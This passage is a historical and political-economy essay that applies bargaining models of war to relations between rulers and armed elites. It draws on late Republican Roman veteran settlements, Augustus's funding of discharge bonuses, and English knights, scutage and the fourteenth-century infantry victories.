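# Changes in military technology and the bargaining power of armed elites

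## How control of armed force shapes who holds land and revenue

For much of recorded history, rulers could not wage war using only troops who answered solely to them. They relied on armed elites, who personally commanded fighters, weapons or fortifications and held land or revenue partly for that reason. Medieval European barons, with their castles and mounted followers, are the best-known example. Because rulers needed or feared these elites, the elites could bargain with them over property, and a new weapon or way of raising troops could change the terms. Historians have long disputed how far weapons themselves drive political change.

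Rulers usually relied on armed elites because they lacked money. A king who wants soldiers of his own must pay them in peace as well as in war, which requires fiscal capacity, the ability to raise revenue regularly through taxes. A king without it may still have land to give. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney made this argument about Europe in a 2013 article, which is discussed alongside historians' objections in *Feudalism as a Contested Concept*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet. In their account, the Germanic kingdoms that followed the western Roman Empire had weak finances, and Charlemagne, unable to collect taxes, required landholders to supply troops instead. Small landowners avoided the call-up by pooling their land with that of bigger neighbours, who grew bigger still. Because horses and armour were expensive, kings recruited wealthy men and rewarded them with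 more land. Historians have called the resulting arrangement feudal service, meaning military service owed to a lord in return for land held from him. The land also gave these men the means to defy the king who had granted it.

Parts of this account are doubtful. According to Broadstreet, the decay of Roman taxation and the reliance on levies long predate Charlemagne, and mounted shock combat, the charge with the horse's weight behind the lance, belongs to the late eleventh or early twelfth century. If so, shock combat can hardly explain how Charlemagne raised his army. Many medievalists also reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions to be useful, and Susan Reynolds argued in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) that the tidy legal scheme of lords and vassals owed more to later lawyers than to medieval practice. Reynolds's criticism weakens the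 idea that land was exchanged for service under a uniform contract, but it seems compatible with the looser claim that kings short of cash paid fighting men in land.

Dependence on barons did not obviously make kings less secure. Blaydes and Chaney found that rulers in Western Europe and the Islamic Middle East had similarly short reigns until some time in the tenth century, after which European rulers lasted longer, partly because fewer of them lost their thrones to rivals. The timing alone does not establish that feudal service caused the longer reigns, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful subjects always mean weak government.

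One explanation for this kind of stability is that powerful groups refrain from violence because peace secures their privileges. The economic historian Douglass North and his co-authors call a society that works this way a limited access order. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World*, by North, Wallis and colleagues, describes a state with no secure monopoly on violence, where the leading factions divide control of the economy and each takes a share of the rents, meaning income above what open competition would leave them. Fighting shrinks the rents, so the factions have reason to keep the peace most of the time. The rents last only while outsiders cannot compete for them, so the peace depends on keeping people out. *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2009) argues that most societies work this way, that some 25 countries have moved to open competition in politics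 and business, and that the privileges hold back development even as they limit violence. On this view, a baron's estate rewards his service and also gives him a reason not to rebel, since he could lose it.

### What a fight would leave each side

The idea of a limited access order does more to explain why privileges exist than how large they will be or how a new weapon would change them. A simple bargaining model helps with those questions. The political scientist James Fearon set one out for wars between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starting from the puzzle that wars are costly and yet keep happening. In his example, two players must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than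 fighting. A party's outside option is what it could expect to keep if bargaining failed and it fought. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to their outside options.

Suppose a ruler and an armed elite are bargaining over an estate that yields 100. A fight costs each side 10, and the winner takes the estate. If the ruler would win with probability 0.4, fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to him and 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the elite. The elite will accept no less than 50 and the ruler will give up no more than 70, so the elite settles for between 50 and 70. If the ruler then acquires better weapons and would win with probability 0.8, fighting is worth 70 to him and 10 to the elite, which now settles for between 10 and 30. The range has fallen by 40 without a battle. Such a shift may be more visible in records of rents and taxes than in the history of warfare.

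The range is 20 wide in both cases because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting. Fearon's argument that such a range exists assumes that victory has some true probability, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide what they are disputing. Land and revenue meet the last condition better than something like a throne does.

So far the example has treated the elite only as a threat. Suppose the ruler also needs a service from it, such as cavalry for a foreign war or the government of a distant province. The service is worth 30 to him, and he loses it if the two sides fight. If his chance of winning is still 0.8, he will now pay up to 60, the point at which peace is worth as much to him as fighting (100 − 60 + 30 = 70). The lower limit stays at 10. A ruler can therefore have reason to pay an elite for its service even after it has lost the capacity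 to resist him.

The elite may not collect all of that 60. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and pushes the other down to its outside option, which here would leave the elite with 10 however useful it was. To get more, the elite must be able to withhold its service and hold out for a higher price, and the ruler must have no other source for that service. If hired men could do the same work for 12, the most the ruler would pay the elite would drop from 60 to 42.

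If both sides know these numbers, they do not fight. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties may still fight, one of which is that they disagree about who would win. If the ruler puts his chance at 0.8 and the elite puts its own at 0.6, he insists on keeping at least 70 and the elite insists on at least 50, but the estate yields only 100. Talking may not help, since each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and a party that proves its strength by revealing its plans may spoil them. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence and knew what recent reforms had done for his army, put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not have convinced the Russians by announcing its strength, and explaining how it meant to win would have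 given away its advantage. Such errors are easy to make when weapons are untried and armies have been reorganised.

### When strength is about to shift

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. A party that is gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later, so the two sides may fight even when they agree exactly on the odds.

Suppose the estate yields 100 a year for three years. A fight still costs each side 10, and the winner keeps all the remaining revenue. The elite would win with probability 0.6 if it fought now, but after the first year its chance drops to 0.2, perhaps because the ruler is building his own force. Fighting at once is worth 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 to the elite and 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 to the ruler. Their total is 280, compared with 300 in peace, so both could do better without fighting. For example, if the elite took 60 every year, it would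 end with 180 and the ruler with 120.

At the start of the second year, 200 is left, and the ruler can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from fighting but only 80 from the agreement. He will break the agreement or threaten to, and the elite will have to accept at most the 50 that remains after he takes 150. Both sides can foresee this. Even if the ruler gives the elite all of the first year's 100 to buy goodwill, peace is worth at most 150 to the elite. Fighting at once is worth 170, so the elite fights even though fighting is wasteful.

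Nobody in the example is mistaken or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes the example's logic. The most a rising party can credibly promise for the future is what remains to be divided minus what it could then get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the rising party's value for fighting increases from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the example, the ruler's value for fighting rises by 40, from 110 to 150, while peace saves only 20.

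Under Powell's rule, whether the elite fights depends on both the size and the speed of its decline. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.4 after the first year, peace could be worth as much as 190 to it, and it would have no reason to fight. The same is true if its chance fell to 0.2 in two steps, to 0.4 in the second year and 0.2 in the third. An elite can lose much of its military strength without a war if the decline is slow enough for the ruler to compensate it along the way.

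This gives a strengthening ruler a reason for restraint. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because doing so avoids an attack while it is still weak. Within a kingdom, the equivalent would be leaving the nobles their castles for a while or taking them into the new army as officers. In Powell's (2013) model, from *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, the government of a weak state faces an armed opposition and decides in each period how much to offer it and how fast to disarm it. That is closer to the position of most kings than a shift in power that neither side controls, although a ruler under threat from abroad may not feel free to go slowly.

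A theory of wars between states may also apply to a ruler and his barons, because they too often had no authority above them. Fearon notes that a central government in a well-ordered state threatens reprisals against anyone who uses force, while no such authority stands over states. Powell finds the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy. One weakness of the example is that it treats each side as one person. Armed elites quarrelled among themselves, and some members could do well out of a deal that ruined the rest. Powell also models a divided state, in which the faction in power may choose a foreign war over a settlement that would be better for the country, because winning improves its hold on office.

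### Four questions about any new way of fighting

A weapon or method of raising troops affects bargaining over land and revenue by changing what an effective force costs, who pays for it, whose cooperation it needs, and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

The cost of an effective force determines who has a useful outside option. If only a king can afford one, everyone else's chance of winning falls, as when the ruler's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If a villager can afford an effective weapon, people who were not party to the bargain may have to be included. Keeping a force also costs money in peacetime, and Powell shows that this expense can itself be a reason for war, because a party may prefer one attempt to remove a threat to paying indefinitely to deter it. Suppose the ruler's chance of winning stays at 0.8 for all three years, and he must spend 15 a year on garrisons as long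 as the elite stays armed. Peace leaves him at most 205, because he must pay 45 for garrisons and at least 50 to the elite. A fight that ends the threat is worth 230 to him.

In the earlier example, the service worth 30 is cooperation. It may come from horsemen, or from the people who cast guns, drive supply wagons or keep accounts. A change in warfare can make one group indispensable and end the ruler's dependence on another. The numbers in the example depend as much on the available substitutes as on skill, which is why the price of hired men mattered.

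Two forces that cost the same can have opposite political effects, depending on who pays for them. In Blaydes and Chaney's account, barons came to battle with privately financed equipment and their own archers and infantry. Such a force could go home or change sides and still be able to fight. Soldiers who live on the ruler's wages have less to fall back on if they defy him, but the ruler then depends on whoever supplies the taxes or loans that fund those wages.

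The balance between attack and defence changes the width of the bargaining range as well as its position. For the elite that settles for between 10 and 30, suppose that striking first adds 0.05 to either side's chance of winning. The ruler can now expect 75 from attacking first, and the elite can expect 15 from doing the same, so only settlements between 15 and 25 are safe from both. If striking first adds 0.1, the two limits meet at 20 and the range disappears. Strong walls widen the range, so that if they lower the attacker's chance by 0.1, any settlement from 0 to 40 will hold. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often eliminates the range by itself, and observes that even in July 1914 European leaders did not reason as if it had. He thinks it more likely that a narrow range makes other causes of war harder to overcome. He adds that, contrary to the common view of offensive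 weapons, a weapon that makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate rarer, may make fighting so dangerous for parties who care most about survival that they would accept more settlements.

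## Soldiers, generals and confiscated land in the late Roman Republic

The civil wars that ended the Roman Republic moved much Italian land into the hands of soldiers, and new weapons had almost nothing to do with it. A legionary of the 30s BC used the same kinds of sword, shield and heavy javelin as his great-grandfather. The Greek biographer Plutarch credited a new javelin to Gaius Marius, the general usually credited with reforming the army. Its wooden rivet supposedly broke on impact, so that the javelin did more to disable the enemy's shield. Archaeologists have found many javelins of the period, but none modified in this way, as the historian Bret Devereaux points out in *The Marian Reforms Weren’t a Thing* (2023), a post on his blog ACOUP. Legions also came to fight in cohorts of about 480 men instead of maniples of about 120, but commanders had probably tried cohorts in Spain before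 Marius, and the larger unit needed no new equipment.

The bargain between soldiers and their commanders changed far more. By the 40s BC soldiers expected a general to find them farms, and a general with enough soldiers could take farms from other citizens. Historians used to trace this to a single recruitment reform, but most specialists now doubt it happened.

### The levy of 107 BC

Rome levied its legions from citizens whose property, as recorded in the census, met a set minimum. The rule made practical sense because soldiers bought most of their own equipment. Men below the minimum, the *capite censi* or "those counted by heads", normally served in the fleet. Ancient writers disagree about the amount. Livy gives 11,000 asses (bronze coins), Polybius 400 drachmas and Cicero 1,500 asses. Many modern historians arranged these figures into a series of cuts by a state that was running out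 of qualified men.

Appian's *Civil Wars* gives some support to the idea of a shortage. It describes rich landowners who bought or seized their neighbours' small farms and worked them with slaves, whom the army did not call up, while poverty, taxes and military service reduced the number of free Italians. But Appian was writing nearly three centuries later. Devereaux suggests on ACOUP that Italy's population was in fact rising faster than its farmland, which would have left more men without property. If he is right, Rome had plenty of men but too few farms for them, and this may matter more for what followed than any shortage of recruits.

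In 107 BC Marius won the consulship, Rome's highest annual office, and took command of a war in North Africa. The historian Sallust, writing about 65 years later, says that Marius ignored the census classes and enrolled anyone who wanted to go, mostly men without property. On the standard account, this decision produced the armies that brought down the Republic. The Italian scholar Emilio Gabba gave the most influential modern version of this account in articles of 1949 and 1951, although he thought that Marius had only confirmed a long trend. Gabba argued that poor volunteers made a career of soldiering and depended on their general for a livelihood, until the army was divided into the personal followings of individual commanders.

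Little of the recruitment story has held up. In 205 BC Scipio Africanus, whom the Senate had refused a levy, took volunteers for his invasion of Africa. Scipio Aemilianus enlisted some 4,000 for Spain in 134 BC in similar circumstances. In earlier emergencies Rome had also called on men without property, and even on slaves, whom it freed first. Marius was on bad terms with the Senate, and Sallust notes that his volunteers gave him a larger army than it had authorised, so he may have been using a familiar way to get around it. When he later took command against the Cimbri, a northern people then threatening Italy, he used an army that his predecessor had levied in the ordinary way. Rome still used the levy in 55, 52, 50 and 49 BC, and again in AD 6 and 9. It completed no census between 69 and 28 BC, so officials can hardly have enforced the property rule by the end of the Republic, but that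 was decades after Marius enlisted his volunteers in 107 BC.

John Rich argued in 1983 that there is no clear evidence that armies were drawn mainly from the propertyless at the start of the first century BC, and perhaps none before the Social War of 91 to 87 BC, which Rome fought against its Italian allies. François Cadiou's *L'armée imaginaire* (2018) extends the doubt to the rest of the century. Almost every recruitment that ancient writers describe was conscription, and volunteers appear mainly in private armies raised by men without public office. Some soldiers took their own slaves on campaign. Cicero calls soldiers poor, but he could say the same of citizens in the highest census class. In ACOUP's *Gap Week* (2026), Devereaux reported that specialists had already abandoned the idea of the "Marian reforms" as an event, but that general histories had not.

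*El ejército romano como agente político y social* (Cadiou 2025), a study of Gabba's work, links the persistence of the older view partly to Gabba's family background in the patriotic tradition of Italian unification, which admired citizen militias. That background does not make Gabba wrong. The more serious objection is that he assumed, without showing it, that poor recruits became professionals and that professionals stopped caring about the state. In Sallust's account, however, Marius appeals to his recruits' sense of civic duty.

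The Oxford historian Peter Brunt often appears as a defender of the standard account, but he conceded much of this. He thought the reform of 107 had very little significance and that calling the army "professional" was misleading. He did defend the connection between the army and the land. In his view the legions consisted largely of conscripted countrymen who wanted farms, and the Senate's failure to provide them gave ambitious generals a following. He thought Gabba "wholly mistaken" in holding that veterans normally did not want to return to the land. Cadiou plays down the soldiers' desire for land, but his case is weaker here because they kept demanding it for the next sixty years.

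### Why soldiers looked to their general

The Roman Republic had no pensions for soldiers. Commanders shared out plunder at the end of a campaign, as Livy repeatedly records for 201 to 167 BC, and the state sometimes founded colonies on conquered land. Neither practice gave a discharged soldier a claim he could enforce. Land grants usually required a law, and an ordinary soldier's best hope of getting land was a politician who wanted his support, most often his former commander.

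Marius's veterans got their land through Saturninus, a tribune (a magistrate who could propose laws to the people), who in 103 BC carried a law giving each of them 100 iugera, about 25 hectares, in the province of Africa. The figure comes from a single short biography of the fourth century AD, which is poor evidence, though several towns in what is now Tunisia later honoured Marius as their founder. In 100 BC Saturninus carried a second law, for land in Gaul, and made senators swear to uphold it. His gangs had been driving off opposing voters with stones and clubs. After they killed a candidate for the consulship, the Senate turned to Marius, who put down Saturninus, his own ally. It is uncertain how much of the Gallic land any veteran received.

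In 88 BC a tribune had the popular assembly transfer command of the war against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, from the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla to Marius. Sulla appealed to his troops, who hoped for plunder in the East and feared that Marius would take other men in their place. They marched on Rome, although all but one of Sulla's senior officers refused to go with them. Soldiers of any background might have resented losing a profitable campaign, so the march can be explained without assuming an army of landless volunteers.

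Sulla returned from the East in 83 BC with five legions and some other forces, about 40,000 men according to an ancient count reproduced in Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*. The nineteenth-century historian Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, thought that years of campaigning had "weaned" these men from politics and attached them to a general who forgave them everything, including mutiny. Appian also calls them devoted to Sulla.

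Sulla's opponents had much less devoted soldiers. In Appian's narrative of the civil war in Italy, about 6,000 men changed sides after one defeat, and a legion from Lucania followed them. When a general named Marcius led his army into an ambush, one legion marched away without orders and most of the rest went home in groups, leaving him seven cohorts. If generals had turned their armies into personal followings, as Gabba believed, it is hard to explain why so many men left as soon as their generals began to lose. Brunt thought such ties mattered much less, and the American historian Erich Gruen found no evidence of a separate "military mentality". Appian's evidence fits their view better. Soldiers seem to have stayed with commanders who, like Sulla, could win and reward them.

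### Sulla's settlers

After his victory in 82 BC, Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, a procedure called proscription. The state confiscated and sold their property. Appian counts about 40 senators and 1,600 knights, the wealthy order below the Senate, and says that more senators were added later. Other ancient totals range from about 500 in the first days to 4,700. Mommsen, quoted by Appian's translator, saw no real contradiction, since the lists stayed open for months and the victims included people of lower rank. Accusers mostly targeted the rich, and Sulla's supporters were among those who bought the confiscated property. Plutarch says that one buyer was Marcus Crassus, later the richest man in Rome.

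Sulla also punished whole communities that had backed the other side. He fined some and demolished the walls of others, and in many he seized land and houses for his troops. Mommsen places most of the settlements in Etruria, for example at Faesulae and Arretium, and others at Praeneste, near Rome, and at Pompeii. The soldiers served as garrisons. Appian explains that their titles to the land depended on Sulla's settlement, so they were its "stoutest champions" even after his death.

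Appian gives the number of these veterans as 120,000, and Mommsen reports the same figure for the allotments. That is three times the force that landed with Sulla in 83 BC. Men who joined him during the war, including the legions that the young Gnaeus Pompey raised in Picenum, could account for some of the difference. But Appian also credits Sulla with 23 legions, and 23 legions of a little over 5,000 men come to 120,000. The total may therefore have been calculated from full-strength legions, and it is probably too high because few legions would have been at full strength after a civil war. No reliable ancient figure survives for the area of land.

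The new owners of confiscated land remained insecure. In 78 BC, the year Sulla died, evicted farmers around Faesulae attacked the colonists and took back fields. Fifteen years later, some of Sulla's own veterans, by then in debt, joined the senator Catiline's uprising in the same district, alongside people the settlement had ruined.

### What happened to a general who disarmed

Pompey's career shows why a general might hesitate to dismiss his army. After conquering much of the eastern Mediterranean, he landed in Italy in late 62 BC and disbanded his troops. He then asked the Senate to confirm his arrangements in the East and to provide land for his men. His rivals blocked both requests for more than two years. In the bargaining model's terms, he had given up his outside option before reaching an agreement, so the Senate no longer needed to make concessions.

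Julius Caesar, as consul in 59 BC, broke the deadlock by allying with Pompey and Crassus. His first land law provided for buying land from willing sellers at its census value, partly with revenue from Pompey's conquests. Leading senators opposed it even though it confiscated nothing, and Caesar got it passed with Pompey's veterans in the Forum and violence against his fellow consul. A second law distributed public land in Campania, south of Rome. Suetonius says that 20,000 citizens with three or more children received plots there, not all of them soldiers.

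Senators fought the land law of 59 BC even though it paid for the land, probably in part because Pompey would get the political credit. A general who settled thousands of men could count on their votes, and perhaps their armed support, for years afterwards. Pompey's rivals in the Senate might well have preferred that nobody receive land to seeing him provide it. This motive is harder to document for 59 BC than for 41 BC, when it appears openly in the sources.

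### The confiscations of 41 BC

After Caesar's murder in 44 BC, Mark Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian seized power as triumvirs, a board of three with a five-year term. They needed legions to fight Caesar's killers but had little money to pay them. They revived proscription and promised the soldiers the land and houses of eighteen Italian cities, chosen for their wealth. After the victory at Philippi in 42 BC, Octavian had to give the soldiers the promised property.

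Appian gives the fullest account of the confiscations. The chosen cities asked that all Italy share the burden, or that the cities be picked by lot. They also asked that the owners at least be paid the value of their land, but there was no money. Evicted families crowded into Rome's forum and temples, protesting that they had done no wrong and that the state was treating them like a conquered people. Soldiers took more than their allotted share and picked the best fields, and Octavian's rebukes had no effect. The losers included the poet Horace, who had fought on the losing side at Philippi, and, by the usual account, Virgil. Appian reports a complaint that colonisation was worse than proscription, because proscription had at least targeted enemies.

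No ancient writer gives a dependable total for the men who received land that year, but modern estimates are often around 50,000. Appian, who is better on the politics than on the numbers, explains that the triumvirs needed the soldiers because their term was running out, and the soldiers needed the triumvirs because a new government might cancel the grants. Octavian could not postpone the rewards while enemies still held the sea and were cutting off Rome's food.

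The soldiers in this account were not obedient dependants either. When Octavian was late for a division of land, a centurion named Nonius told them to show more respect, and they stoned him, chased him into the river and killed him. Octavian reproached them, left the punishment of the guilty to their own consciences and went on distributing land, some of it to men who had not earned it. He borrowed from temples to give the soldiers more.

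Octavian's unpopularity with the evicted helped him with the army, because the soldiers saw him taking abuse for their sake. Antony's wife Fulvia and his brother Lucius, who was consul, therefore tried to delay the settlement until Antony came home from the East, so that Octavian would not get all the credit. When the soldiers grew too impatient for any delay, Fulvia and Lucius demanded that friends of Antony lead the colonies for his legions, and these men let the troops commit worse outrages to win their favour. Lucius then took up the cause of the dispossessed as well. Octavian besieged him in Perusia, modern Perugia, and starved the city into surrender early in 40 BC. He meant to let his soldiers plunder it, but Appian says that a citizen set fire to his own house and the wind spread the flames across the town.

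The landowners of the eighteen cities lost their land because they had no fighters of their own and the triumvirs did not need their service. The armies they faced carried the same arms as earlier Roman armies, but there were several of them in one country, and their commanders were competing for the same soldiers by offering them other people's property.

### Paying soldiers out of taxes

Octavian defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC and, as Augustus, ruled without a serious rival until his death in AD 14. He listed his deeds and spending in an inscription, the *Res Gestae*, which survives nearly complete. He says that about 500,000 citizens swore him a military oath, and that he settled more than 300,000 of them in colonies or sent them home, and gave them all land or money.

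This time Augustus paid for the land he assigned to soldiers. In 30 and 14 BC he gave towns in Italy about 600 million sesterces and towns in the provinces about 260 million. CSUN's *Augustus' Finances*, a table based largely on the inscription, assigns roughly 100 million of the provincial money to 30 BC and 160 million to 14 BC. At 1,000 sesterces a iugerum, the price that the agricultural writer Columella gave for unworked land several decades later, the Italian purchases would cover 600,000 iugera, or about 1,500 square kilometres. The real area could easily have been half or twice that.

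The Res Gestae is propaganda, and Augustus chose what to include. He boasts of being the first founder of soldiers' colonies to pay for the land but does not mention the fields he took in 41 BC. Payment does not prove that the owners sold willingly, and Cassius Dio, a Roman senator of the early third century, says that Augustus also turned out Italian communities that had sided with Antony. The sums he reports are more credible because he published them to people who had received the money. His statement that about 120,000 men in his colonies each received 1,000 sesterces in 29 BC is also more credible, and it is the best headcount of settled veterans from the period. That figure is higher than most modern estimates for 41 BC and covers men settled over more than a decade.

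Buying land for veterans cost too much to continue indefinitely, and Augustus could afford it at first largely because he had captured the treasure of Egypt. In 13 BC he fixed the length of service and replaced land with a cash payment on discharge. Dio reports that the soldiers were neither pleased nor angry, while other people began to hope that nobody would rob them of their property again. Between 7 and 2 BC these payments cost 400 million sesterces. In AD 6 Augustus set up a military treasury to fund them permanently, contributing 170 million from his own fortune. Dio gives the bonus for a legionary as 12,000 sesterces, so this contribution would have covered about 14,000 men, a few years' worth of discharges at most.

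Augustus raised the rest through a 5 per cent tax on inheritances, with exemptions for close relatives and the poor, and a 1 per cent tax on goods sold at auction. These taxes fell on citizens in Italy, who had paid no regular direct tax since 167 BC. Landowners who might once have had whole estates confiscated for a colony now paid a twentieth of certain legacies, and veterans no longer depended on their general winning a civil war to provide for their retirement.

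Regular payment might not have been enough on its own to make land titles safe. Competition between generals had also ended, so a soldier who disliked his terms had no rival commander to offer him better ones. Even then, security was limited. Emperors still seized the estates of senators convicted of treason, and soldiers on the Danube mutinied in AD 14, complaining that officers kept them on for decades and then gave them swamp or mountainside instead of farmland.

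Senators still resented the 5 per cent inheritance tax. Dio says that in AD 13, when anger was so strong that a revolt seemed possible, Augustus asked the Senate to suggest another way to raise the money. He forbade his heirs to speak so that nobody would take their views for his. The senators said they would accept anything except the existing tax. Augustus proposed a levy on fields and houses and at once sent men out to list everyone's property, after which the senators decided to keep the inheritance tax.

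## Foot soldiers against knights in the fourteenth century

Augustus had enough tax revenue to pay his soldiers instead of giving them farms. The kings who ruled England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 had far less money, and the mounted knights they relied on were expensive to equip. In *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, the military historian Clifford Rogers (1993) puts the price of a knight's three horses, armour and weapons in the mid-thirteenth century at about £32, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century a crossbowman could equip himself for as little as 15s 4d (a pound was 20 shillings and a shilling was 12 pence), about one-fortieth as much. The ratio is only a rough guide, because armour and the value of money both changed in the roughly 150 years between these prices. In 1326 an English knight earned 2 shillings a day and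 a foot soldier 2 pence, one-twelfth as much.

A knight also had to feed his horses and keep in practice between wars. The Norman kings covered these costs by granting estates to their leading followers in return for a fixed number of knights, and these lords often settled knights on parts of the land. An estate large enough to support one knight was called a knight's fee. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare puts the income of a lord with a single manor in the 1200s at £10 to £20 a year, so a £32 outfit would have cost him about one and a half to three years' income. The blog also estimates that England had about 4,500 knights at that time but no more than 1,300 a century later, although some men rich enough for knighthood avoided the title. French kings could muster many more, which gave English kings a reason to look for other kinds of soldier.

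### How men on foot beat cavalry

In Rogers's account, foot soldiers of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries were useful in battle but rarely decided it. They could stop an attack by forming a wall of spears and crossbows, but they could not easily attack. The knights changed from riding horses to warhorses behind this wall and prepared to charge.

A cavalry charge worked largely by frightening men on foot into breaking their line. If they stood close together with long pikes levelled, the horses had to run onto the points, and many would stop or swerve. Men with clubs and halberds, which are axe blades on long shafts, could then attack the knights who had lost their momentum in the crowd. The method suited townsmen and peasants because it required cheap weapons and steady nerves. Rogers points out that the county of Flanders brought a larger army to Courtrai in 1302 than the whole kingdom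 of France did. The formation's great weakness was that it made an easy target. At Falkirk, English archers shot gaps in the Scottish spear formations, and cavalry then rode into them.

The Flemings, who were rebelling against the French king, had also chosen their ground well at Courtrai. The French knights had no room to form up before they charged, and their horses struggled in the swamp. When the charge failed to break the Flemish line, the knights could not escape, and about a thousand died. The Scots trapped an English army in much the same way at Bannockburn in 1314, and the chronicler Thomas Gray wrote that they were following the Flemish example. At Morgarten in 1315, Swiss infantry ambushed an Austrian army in a mountain pass. Rogers warns against reading too much into these three victories, because the winners depended on unusual terrain and on their enemies' mistakes. The French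 knights beat the Flemish infantry on ground that suited cavalry better, at Mons-en-Pévèle in 1304 and at Cassel in 1328.

He treats the battle of Laupen in 1339 as the real change. Swiss soldiers with pikes and halberds, who had no cavalry, met a larger army of Burgundian nobles and infantry in the open and defeated it. Seven years later, at Crécy, Edward III of England beat a French army about three times the size of his own. His knights and other men-at-arms (heavily armoured soldiers of any rank) dismounted and held their lances like pikes, while his archers shot at the French horsemen as they approached. The French charges arrived in disorder and met a solid line. The French could not break up this line with arrows, as the English had done to the Scots, because the English shot so much better. Edward had chosen to defend a slope, which also helped, though the ground mattered less than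 at Courtrai.

The English longbow was about six feet long, and archers drew it to the ear. Earlier Welsh bows were about four feet long and drawn only to the chest. The force needed to draw a bow rises steadily with the distance, so each extra inch of draw stores more energy than the one before. Rogers estimates that the longer bow and longer draw together stored about 50 percent more energy, which may have been enough for an arrow to pierce armour instead of glancing off. Shooting such a bow took great strength. The 138 longbows that divers recovered from the *Mary Rose*, a warship that sank in 1545, had draw weights of 100 to 180 pounds, and the skeletons of archers on board had twisted spines and compressed forearms.

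Historians disagree about how much the bow itself mattered. DeVries (1996), in *Infantry warfare in the early fourteenth century*, examined nineteen battles from 1302 to 1347 and concluded that the winners usually succeeded because a disciplined line of infantry took up a defensive position and held it. He applies this to the longbow victories as well. The battle of Laupen supports him, since the Swiss won it without longbows. Both sides agree that a ruler or a town could now win a battle with men who cost a fraction of what a knight did.

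Jim Bradbury and Bryce Lyon go further and argue that infantry was already as important as cavalry in earlier centuries. If they are right, the change after 1302 was smaller than the word "revolution" suggests. Rogers concedes that older historians neglected infantry but replies that cavalry charges still decided battles such as Bouvines in 1214.

Battles against infantry killed many more nobles than battles between knights. Knights preferred to capture each other for ransom, and only three of some 900 knights who fought at Brémule in 1119 died. Most townsmen and peasants were not worth ransoming, and pikemen who stopped to take prisoners would have opened a gap in their own line. The Flemings at Courtrai took none. In the bargaining model, a higher risk of death should make a noble settle for less. The same applies to commoners, whom knights killed just as freely, including about 6,000 Flemings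 at Cassel. When fighting becomes deadlier for both sides, the range of possible settlements widens without favouring either.

### How English lords exchanged service for money

English landholders were paying money in place of military service long before Courtrai. The crown was already collecting this payment, called scutage, under Henry I (1100–1135). A landholder paid a set sum for each knight's fee and stayed at home. Feudal service usually lasted only about forty days, which was too short for a campaign in France, but a king could keep hired men for as long as he could pay them. The infantry victories therefore cannot explain why feudal service started to decline, though they may have made kings less eager to revive it.

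The landholders' legal position was also improving. Originally a lord could use his own court to evict a tenant who failed to serve him. Scott Waugh's *Tenure to Contract* dates the decisive weakening of this power to between about 1180 and 1220. By then royal courts were protecting tenants against eviction and heirs against being passed over. Tenants still formally owed service for their land, but if they failed to serve, lords found it much harder to take the land back.

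Edward I (1272–1307) began to contract with his greatest landholders to bring companies of soldiers for pay, and Edward III made this the normal way to raise armies. In 1374 the earl of March contracted to serve the Crown for a year at the usual wages and double the usual bonus, known as "regard". He then hired Sir John Strother to bring a company of his own. According to *Profit and Loss in the Hundred Years War*, a study of these contracts, March paid Strother £213 17s for the first quarter's wages and £326 13s 4d for the first half-year's regard, better terms than the Crown had given March. Strother was in a dispute with the earl of Salisbury's nephew, so he may also have valued a powerful lord's protection.

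In 1385 Richard II called out the feudal host for an invasion of Scotland, the first such summons since 1327 and the last in English history. The army that marched was an ordinary contract army, so Richard probably wanted the scutage that absent landholders would owe. *English invasion of Scotland (1385)*, an encyclopedia article, reports the historian Jonathan Sumption's suspicion that Richard never meant to collect it and wanted something to bargain with. The demand caused an uproar, and Richard told Parliament that he had never intended to enforce it. In return, his captains gave up the recruitment bonuses that the Crown owed them, so the king still gained financially from an obligation that no longer produced soldiers.

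The lords kept nearly everything the original grants had given them. They passed their estates to their heirs, although the Crown still charged an heir for taking possession and controlled the lands of heirs under age until the seventeenth century. The greatest lords sat in Parliament. They also kept armed followers, whom they now rewarded with annual fees instead of land, an arrangement historians call "bastard feudalism". The medievalist K. B. McFarlane at first thought this system arose because the feudal host had declined and kings needed armies. *Bastard Feudalism in England in the Fourteenth Century* reports that he later saw it as an ordinary part of English society, in peace as well as war.

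Lords who stopped owing service in person thus remained an armed elite. At Crécy, royal officials had raised most of the English archers directly from the shires and from Wales. Later in the century, however, archers served mainly in companies that lords and knights recruited and led, so the king came to obtain much of the military value of common soldiers through the elite they were supposed to be replacing. The change was greater for the king, who had to find wages for everyone. *A ‘Bastard Feudal’ State* (2015) describes English kings gradually replacing foreign mercenaries with armies of their own subjects. They paid for these armies with taxes that Parliament granted.

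### Did military weight bring political weight?

Rogers calls the rise of common foot soldiers between about 1302 and the 1350s the Infantry Revolution. He argues that commoners' new importance in battle helped them gain political power. Scholars have made a similar argument about nineteenth-century conscription. Rogers thinks the link was clearest in Flanders. The craft guilds there, which organised the town militias, gained political power after the Battle of Courtrai, made their own laws and controlled their own finances.

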